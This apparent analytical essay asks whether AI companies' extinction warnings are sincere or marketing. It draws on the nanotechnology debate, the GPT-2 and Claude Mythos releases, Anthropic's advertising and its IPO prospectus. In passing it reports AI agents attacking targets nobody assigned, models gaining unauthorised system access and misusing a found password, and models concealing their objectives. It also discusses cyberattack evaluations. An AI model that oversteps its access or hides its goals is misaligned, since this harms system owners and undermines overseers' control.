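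"Nanotechnology" thus came to mean mostly new materials and small components, and Drexler renamed his own goal molecular manufacturing. Part of that goal's appeal survived in talk of cures and clean energy. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether or when anyone might develop molecular manufacturing. Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's scientific adviser, was one of the people who questioned Drexler for the organization in January 2015.

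### A public that had hardly heard of it

Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. About half of the respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one, but 44% were unsure. Unfamiliarity was not strongly linked to fear in these surveys, although studies of earlier technologies had suggested that people fear what they do not know.

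Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers identically worded questions. The public worried more about five of the seven dangers listed, including loss of privacy, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. The researchers worried more about pollution and new health problems. Seven years after Joy's essay, self-replicating robots ranked last among the dangers. About one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers saw them as a risk, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009).

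The researchers' concern deserves some weight because they were speaking about their own field. Scheufele explained that they were saying only "we don't know", because nobody had done the research, and were not reporting known harm. This was a modest claim about materials that anyone could test, although a cynic could add that calling for more research suits researchers.

In December 2006, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how learning more about nanotechnology would affect the public's view of it. They described the experiment in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) and published the journal version in 2009. About 1,500 Americans read a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology, and about 350 others read the definition plus one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. Everyone then rated the balance on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh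 benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

The researchers also measured people's values. Individualists want to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put more weight on the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank, and egalitarians are not. The table shows average ratings for the two combinations that usually disagree most about technological risk.

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
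|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information moved the two groups apart without changing the overall average. The shifts are small and come from dividing about 350 people into four types, so the exact figures are uncertain. The risk paragraph covered inhaled particles, pollution and hidden surveillance devices but not self-copying machines, so even fairly dull information can divide people.

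This undermined the hope that nanotechnology would become more popular as people learnt about it. That hope was based on polls in which people familiar with nanotechnology liked it more. In Kahan's data, people familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease, guns and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, summarise two further experiments. In the first, people tended to adopt the view of whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts with differing values appeared on both sides, people's opinions converged. In the second, describing nanotechnology as a defence against something alarming, such as a biological attack, made people think nanotechnology was riskier. An AI company that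 advertises its models as protection against cyberattacks might likewise make them seem riskier, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was about to provoke public conflict, as nuclear power and GM food had. It did not do so on anything like the same scale. Their results fit AI better, since worry about extinction rose among American liberals after 2023 but stayed flat among conservatives.

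### How an "if" turns into a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the debate about the distant future of nanotechnology was a mistake. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a slide in three steps. Someone begins with a possibility, for example that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years. They then name a consequence, that the world would need a new economic order to cope with abundance. Finally, they say that people must start preparing for it now. By this point they have dropped the "if", and the audience is discussing how to respond to something that nobody has shown to be likely.

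Critics contribute to this as much as enthusiasts do. Someone who argues passionately against immortality pills helps make them sound imminent. Nordmann's complaint is similar to Lee Vinsel's later one about "criti-hype", criticism that accepts and spreads the inflated claims of a technology's sellers.

Nordmann objected that the slide presents thought experiments as foresight, often by treating whatever the laws of physics allow as something engineers can build. He also argued that it reverses the burden of proof, so that doubters have to justify not preparing, and that it wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on remote futures when present technologies need attention. Scheufele's survey gives this last point some support, because the researchers worried mainly about pollution and health, not robots.

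He used global warming as a contrast. The public and politicians, he wrote, first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, instead of starting with a debate about the ethics of life under water.

### When waiting is a mistake

The best reply to Nordmann is that proof may come too late. Joy feared that the step to self-copying machines could come suddenly, and that people who put off the right decision until the end might no longer be able to make it. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely.

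However, severity alone doesn't justify precautions, because anyone can invent a catastrophe and demand precautions against it. Timing is a better guide. Waiting is reasonable if the period between clear evidence and serious harm is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose an international agreement takes five years to negotiate. If the first working assembler would appear ten years before a dangerous one, governments can wait until it appears to start negotiating. If clear evidence would come only one year before the danger, they have to start while there is still doubt. The scale of the precaution matters too, since a feasibility study requires far less sacrifice than abandoning a whole branch of science.

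By this test, Nordmann was mostly right about nanotechnology. In 2000 nobody had built an assembler, researchers didn't agree on how to build one, and getting from laboratory work to grey goo would have taken many visible steps. Joy's proposal would have given up real benefits to avoid a danger that has not appeared. Drexler's request for an independent scientific review was much easier to justify, because a review would have produced better evidence about whether the "if" was true.

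Nordmann was less convincing about AI. One of his examples of the reversed burden of proof came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. Nordmann compared this with the reasoning of creationists and called the prospect incredible. Bostrom's caution looks like the better judgement nineteen years later, when AI, by Amodei's account, helps build its own successors.

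Nordmann also suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether somebody is already funding research based on it. Superintelligence meets this test, since companies are spending enormous sums on reaching it. Extinction is a further step, where the "if" still matters. Hubinger kept the "if" by giving a probability. Readers drop it when they turn "above 10%" into "AI will kill us", and so do companies when they treat superintelligence as inevitable and discuss only who should build it. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, took a similar middle position in the nanotechnology debate, accepting speculation as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

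### Why mass alarm never came

Alarm about grey goo stayed mostly among people who already followed technology, although the scenario seemed likely to cause public panic. It was catastrophic, uncontrollable and unfamiliar, which puts it near the top of both of Slovic's dimensions of perceived risk. It also had a memorable name, a famous essay and a novel by a bestselling author, Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002).

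The simplest reason is that few others were listening. Over 80% of the Americans in Kahan's experiment had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. No striking accident had brought it to their attention, and there was no runaway assembler to photograph. The products in shops were things like stain-resistant clothing, sunscreen and sports equipment, which are useful but hard to connect with catastrophe. Many buyers may not have known that nanotechnology was involved. In 2006, after a campaign group pressed for regulation of products containing silver nanoparticles, Amazon and another retailer removed mentions of nanotechnology from their descriptions of them. Scheufele and colleagues write that the public hardly noticed.

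Planners had also studied earlier disputes. NISE Network's *Public Perception* lists nuclear power and GM food among the precedents that people cited as warnings. Organisers therefore brought citizens into the discussion early. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, half of the participants in groups held in 2005 ended up positive about nanotechnology and 32% neutral, but 55% wanted mandatory government controls. These groups may have improved relations between scientists and the people who attended, but they can't explain much of the national calm, because most of the country had never heard of nanotechnology. Nobody can say how much each of the other causes contributed, because there is only one history to examine.

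Hardly any of these conditions hold for AI. More than a billion people use it, so a warning about AI concerns something they know, and an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face makes the news. Scheufele and colleagues found that university and industry scientists were among the public's most trusted sources on nanotechnology, whereas about three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

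AI companies also cannot easily separate the promise from the danger, as the funders of nanotechnology did. The National Nanotechnology Initiative could abandon the assembler, a machine that would copy itself, and still produce better materials, such as those used in sunscreen. A frontier AI company sells general ability, which makes a model more useful to customers but also more dangerous if its makers cannot control it.

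## Are AI companies' warnings advertising? The record and the arguments

AI companies' warnings can be read as hype because, if the same ability makes a model both valuable and dangerous, a company that warns of the danger also tells people something about the value. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* connected the idea with AI doom, and Richard Seymour applied it to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

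The word fits them imperfectly, because it describes an outside critic who believes a seller's inflated claims and turns them into a warning. Hubinger works on the models and has his own evidence, whether strong or weak. To call his warning hype, a critic needs to show that it is inflated, or at least that it is profitable.

### Three ways a warning could pay

One argument is that warning that AI is dangerous advertises its power. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He argues that companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction.

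Some warnings work better as advertising than others. A warning that criminals could use a model to break into banks implies that the model is good at hacking and does what its user asks. An alignment warning suggests that the model may not do what anybody asks, which is a serious defect in a product meant to handle buyers' email. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, for example, would be poor advertising.

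Investors may react to a warning differently from customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that shares in an AI company will return twice their price if AI turns out to be ordinary software, and ten times their price if it transforms the economy. A warning convinces an investor that AI will be transformative, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Since the shares return nothing if everyone dies, the expected return is 0.9 × 10, or nine times the price. That is still far more than twice the price, because AI's power raises the value of the shares much more than the danger lowers it. This calculation leaves out the strict rules that a frightened public might demand, which would lower returns if people survive.

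The distraction argument is that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental harm the companies do. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks AI is far more likely to kill somebody's grandmother through a badly automated refusal of medical cover. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave the distraction argument little support, but they measured what readers worry about, and the argument may instead concern newspaper space and lawmakers' time. Counting articles or hearings about present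 harms before and after a big warning would be a better test.

The remaining argument, regulatory capture, is the most popular of the three, according to Alexander. It holds that if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may leave it to a few large, well-connected companies. Bode argues almost the reverse, that fear pushes lawmakers to pass laws that free the companies from oversight. A company could want both strict rules for newcomers and lenient ones for itself, but evidence for one version of the argument doesn't support the other.

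A related theory explains why none of this has been settled. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, in which expectations rise, are disappointed and collapse within a few years, from "deep hype", which promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can check that promise now, it can attract attention and investment for much longer. Promoters of a broad technology can also revise their promises after a disappointment, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin recovers less easily from failure. The paper counts existential danger among the uncertainties that sustain the hype, and argues that it lets investors present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty.

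This theory goes further than Nordmann's complaint about the lost "if", because it gives investors a reason to prefer claims that stay uncertain. But it is drawn from the public statements of AI's promoters and doesn't measure how investors respond to them. It also fits some warnings badly. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, and companies have issued warnings about hacking that outsiders could test within weeks.

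### Sincere belief that also happens to pay

The more careful critics do not assume that somebody must be lying, though much of the argument over hype does. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, treats Coxon as a useful source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and complains of false attacks on Coxon's character. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

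Honest belief can become effective advertising when investors select for it. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* reports that many investors explicitly urge founders to describe their product as ambitiously as possible. Imagine 100 founders, of whom 20 sincerely believe that AI will either transform the world or end it. Investors fund 30% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, which gives 6 believers and 8 others. The share of believers rises from 20% of all founders to 43% of funded ones. Funding has made the most dramatic view much more common among the people running companies, even though nobody has lied.

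The belief can also justify the business. Seymour says the builders reason much as Amodei does when he explains why Anthropic exists. Someone who accepts this reasoning can warn of extinction, raise money and keep building with a clear conscience.

Seymour has another objection, which does not depend on anyone's motive. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its behaviour as if it had goals, because that helps predict what it will do, but in his view people who issue the warnings then treat these descriptions as real causes that can produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a fair criticism of loose language, but it matters less to the danger than he suggests, because a system can do harm by behaving as if it pursued a goal, whatever is going on inside it. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had given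 them, and the problem for Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents wanted anything. Seymour can still fairly ask whether such behaviour would persist and spread far enough to threaten everyone, and the incident does not settle that.

Even a sceptic can find AI companies' warnings more disturbing as sincere beliefs than as advertising. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes a June article in which Cal Newport mocked as "scary-sounding" an Anthropic paper on AI that builds its successors. In September, Newport called it stunning that several people at one company believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He had started to worry about what people who feared extinction might do, though he still did not share their fear.

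### Experts without shares and executives without fear

Alexander considers all three arguments "clearly false". His best evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Estimates like Hubinger's are therefore not limited to people with a commercial interest in AI.

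This is a strong reply to the idea of a corporate plot, and a fairly good one to the selection argument, since investors do not choose who presents at academic conferences. But people who think AI will change everything are more likely to study it, and those who worry most may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The survey also does not support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable figure for company staff. Newport quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that concern generally increases with seniority. That could be because senior staff know more about the models or because they usually own more of the company.

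Alexander also lists people who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, began warning the public in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although by his own account Hinton had only just left Google. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so owning an AI company does not always lead a person to warn about AI.

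Alexander next replies that the leaders were afraid before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried in an interview that competition would lead companies to neglect safety. This largely rules out the theory that Amodei invented the fear to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It also counts against Ball's claim in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story imposed by the industry. Seymour himself traces that story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But this evidence does not refute the selection argument, which already assumes that founders held their beliefs before anyone funded them.

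Another reply is that many technology executives play down the risk, though they would presumably talk about extinction more if doing so were simply good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

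But these companies are in different businesses. Meta sells advertising and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so both had large revenues to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic started with little more than a claim about the future. A young company could therefore benefit from warning people about AI, and an established one from reassuring them. Sam Altman's record fits this fairly well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, OpenAI had a popular product on sale and he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". He may have changed his mind as he saw how the models behaved, or yielded to investors and lawyers. But if he was being strategic, that implies warnings help an AI company get started and become a nuisance once it has customers.

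A motive does not make a claim false, as the safety of GM food showed. This refutes the argument that a claim is untrue because making it is profitable, but it does not answer Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real and says only that the rewards are real too.

### GPT-2 and the 2023 statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company published a small version and held back the full one, fearing people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. Some people took the concern seriously, but many criticised the decision as overcautious, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

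OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had found that readers thought the model's text fairly credible, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Misuse was therefore possible, but there was no visible harm in those nine months. As with Y2K, this outcome fits both a false alarm and a sensible precaution, though the staged release cost much less than the Y2K preparations.

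OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the warning could hardly have increased sales, but the company was looking for investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. That timing is consistent with the hype reading, but the model itself could have impressed Microsoft, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the warning.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the problem to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with Hinton, Bengio and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed weeks before Nadella said he was not worried. Many people were alarmed that those building AI had signed. Critics, at first mostly on the left, answered that the executives were promoting their products and delaying regulation. The Republican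 politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made similar arguments.

Outsiders could not test the statement, because it set no date and described nothing measurable. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a pause in AI development, much as Coxon later pleaded for restraint. Serazio points out that companies have since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but that does not mean they attracted investors, because ChatGPT was also gaining users at the time.

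### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. In the technical report, Anthropic wrote that the model was so much more capable than its predecessor that the company had decided "not to make it generally available". In the announcement, it reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. The partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

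Independent programmer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning on the day, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England reported that testing of AI risks had intensified. Altman scornfully compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers its targets a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also covered the remark. Altman had signed the 2023 statement himself, but he had his own reasons for disparaging the model because he runs Anthropic's main rival.

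Specialists were less divided than the headlines. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw it as more of the same. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Swire noted that security officers and vendors also have an incentive to stress the worst case. The public therefore heard the company's warning partly from people who, like the company, gain from alarm.

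Unlike the 2023 statement, this warning made claims that outsiders could test. The British government's AI Security Institute had early access and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within about two weeks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

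The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Martin compared it to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview did about as well as its rivals on easier isolated tasks.

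Journalists drew opposite lessons from the same tests. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the full network attack. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* led with the doubt about well-defended systems and said the question was still undecided. Both were accurate, but someone who read only the first would have had a very different idea of the danger from someone who read only the second.

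Later tests supported Anthropic's warning. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the first version had never finished, in 3 of 10. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. At the first rate, this ability would nearly triple in a year, and at the second it would grow almost sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. Altman's company was thus building a model with comparable abilities while he dismissed Anthropic's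 warning about them as marketing.

The claim about power held up well. The claim about harm, that the consequences for economies and public safety could be severe, is harder to judge. About 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired when *Scientific American* reported on them, and Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction, so outsiders could not examine most of the evidence. The ability to find flaws also helps defenders. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on a forum where many people take the risk of human extinction seriously, criticised the suggestion that such a model could break out of any software meant to contain it. It argued that people with better tools for finding flaws should be better at containing new models. Anthropic had made a similar point.

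Anthropic's next steps fit either reading. On 9 June it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public, according to the user-made site mythos.one. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says that Anthropic sells the later 5.1 version under two names. Fable 5.1 refuses risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to other models, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. If this is right, Anthropic used the delay to build safeguards, as a company that believed its own warnings would. A cynic would say the two-month delay served to advertise the product.

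The price is just as ambiguous. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) they put in and $125 per million the model wrote, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.1. The high price fits Altman's bomb shelter comparison a little. But leaked material had described the model as needing much more computing power, which could explain both the price and the slow release without danger or marketing being the reason. And a company that only wanted quick revenue would probably have sold the model to everyone.

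### Using fear in an actual advertisement

Anthropic has also used fear of AI in a television commercial. It announced the campaign on 9 July in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), and the commercial ran during a World Cup quarter-final that weekend. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) describes a burning house, a crowd under facial surveillance and a voice asking who will hit the brakes, followed by rows of gravestones. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire.

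The film sells the company's character, as earlier, less gloomy campaigns had. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) reports an attempt to position Claude as a safe way to solve hard problems, and a later set of films mocked chatbots that carry advertisements. "People want an AI they can trust," Anthropic's head of brand marketing told Creative Salon. This suggests a more plausible sales argument than Serazio's. Customers only need to think that AI in general is dangerous and that this company is the careful one, not that an AI able to kill them must also be good at everyday tasks such as email. Warnings would then help the company much as news of burglaries helps a firm that sells locks.

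It also explains why a company might admit to danger without expecting to lose business. But the position is risky because, as Fast Company Middle East points out, a brand that calls itself the better choice invites people to judge everything it does by that standard. On 30 July, three weeks after announcing the campaign, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Some of the dangers in the film were evidently real, and there was reason to doubt that Anthropic had them under control.

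### Whether warnings bring in money

Marcus makes the boldest claim about money. Every time people scream that AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists put in billions more, so a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. He gives no investment figures to support this. Investment in AI has been rising anyway, and warnings have been frequent, so large investments would follow almost any warning even if the warnings had no effect.

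AI businesses could attract investors without warning about the technology's dangers. In the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Nvidia's value rose about eightfold, from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion, while Huang compared AI to a microwave. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose leaders mostly played the danger down, also did better than the American stock market. This does not prove that warnings are worthless to AI companies, because Nvidia benefits from all of those companies' spending, including any that fear may have encouraged.

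The founding of OpenAI in 2015 is the oldest and clearest case of a warning that brought in resources. Fear of what others might build was part of the justification for founding it, as Seymour notes, and helped win Elon Musk's support. That fear attracted donors and staff to a non-profit laboratory rather than buyers to a product.

There is little or no evidence on whether warnings benefit the companies in other ways. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public by early October 2026, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted in September. Neither has published sales figures that isolate the effect of a warning. No public brand survey appears to show whether Anthropic's commercial made people more willing to use Claude. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found ordinary advertising themes, such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs.

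Martin's judgement is more modest than Marcus's, and easier to defend. He told *Scientific American* that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting disaster. If so, a company could issue too many warnings because nothing discourages it, even if the warnings don't increase its profits.

However, the warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. A man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Altman asked people to lower the temperature, and Platformer asked who had raised it. Nobody can say that company warnings caused the attack, but executives now have a personal reason to want a calmer public. About a quarter of Americans also suspect that the warnings are marketing, which is a problem for a company that depends on trust.

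### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Lobbying is better documented than sales, and the record does not fit the simplest version of regulatory capture, in which large companies use fear to bring about regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, although the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

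Zuckerberg seems to have regarded fear as a threat long before that. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

A company can oppose one state's bill and still want a different law, though, such as a federal licence that only a few firms could obtain. Capture also does not require the whole industry to agree, since one company can favour rules that suit it better than its rivals, which is roughly Karpf's complaint about Amodei's three steps. By April 2026 Fortune was describing Illinois as the latest battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic. The state was considering who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI, and the two companies, which have both warned of catastrophe, disagreed. Alexander is therefore right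 that no common plot explains the warnings, but too quick to call the suspicion of self-interest clearly false.

### How researchers could find out

To test whether warnings bring in business, a study would compare a company that issues one with similar companies that do not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that new business subscriptions rise by 20% at Anthropic in the month after a warning and by 15% at its competitors. It would be hard to credit the warning with more than the extra five percentage points, and crediting it with the full 20% would overstate its effect by a factor of four. Even the five-point difference could be misleading if the warning also helped or hurt the competitors.

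The Mythos announcement is a poor case for this kind of study, because Anthropic announced a better model and a danger on the same day. The September warnings are a better case, since Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei were not launching a product. Researchers would need monthly sales figures from several companies, which have little reason to share them. However, the companies are preparing to sell shares, which requires them to publish more about their finances than before.

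## What would make a warning easier to judge

Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, it had to describe its risks in a prospectus, where false and misleading statements are punishable by law. The day after Coxon resigned, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that talk of extinction had done the company little harm for five years and had helped set it apart from its rivals. In a prospectus, the same talk would be a legal statement that hostile lawyers could quote. If Anthropic had warned the public but not its investors, people would have had good reason to doubt that the warning was sincere.

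### Repeating the warning to investors

Anthropic did repeat the warning in its prospectus, which became public on 26 October. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, by the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

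State of AI had expected lawyers to describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, and much of the document does. One passage, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes the possibility that models will outpace the company's safety measures as something that "could adversely affect our business". But the document also states the risk to humanity plainly, so Anthropic's warnings to the public and to its investors were consistent.

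Listing a risk in a disclosure is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the law mostly pushes companies to mention too many risks rather than too few. Katten, a law firm, says that risk disclosures exist to reduce liability, and that shareholders' suits often accuse a company of concealing or understating a risk. A second Katten article says that the law protects forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and attaches meaningful cautions. An executive who privately thought extinction almost impossible would still have a good reason to list it.

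Length is not much of a guide either. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied how courts and regulators assess risk factor sections. According to the summary in *Generic Risk Factors* (2018), longer and more generic sections were less likely to be judged inadequate, so companies have an incentive to pad them. Firms that face more risk do tend to write more about it, and Anthropic's warning is hardly generic, but a company can easily make a warning longer.

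Reassurance in a prospectus would be more informative than alarm. A company that privately feared a catastrophe would hesitate to tell investors that the danger was negligible, because they could sue if that was false. Statements about the past are also more useful than forecasts, because a company cannot defend a false one as a forecast that turned out wrong. For example, Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information.

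The sentence about humanity, by contrast, gives no probability, so nobody could use it to hold the company to Hubinger's figure or to Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25%, which Nolan reports. A prospectus protects people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

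The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 17% when trading began on 19 November, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, the company's main selling point. The share sale fits that view, but investors may have ignored the warnings and simply wanted a stake in a fast-growing business.

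### What a six-week delay is worth

A costly signal is an act whose cost would probably deter a speaker who didn't mean what they said. Coxon gave up shares that were about to vest, and Kokotajlo risked $2 million. Such acts are good evidence that an employee is sincere, but they reveal little about the employer.

Companies can make sacrifices too. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The IPO went ahead and, as Huamani (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, left the company with a market value of $1.75 trillion and shareholders who expect profits. Eleven days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model.

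The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Someone who saw only the ABC News headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), could easily have assumed that something had gone wrong.

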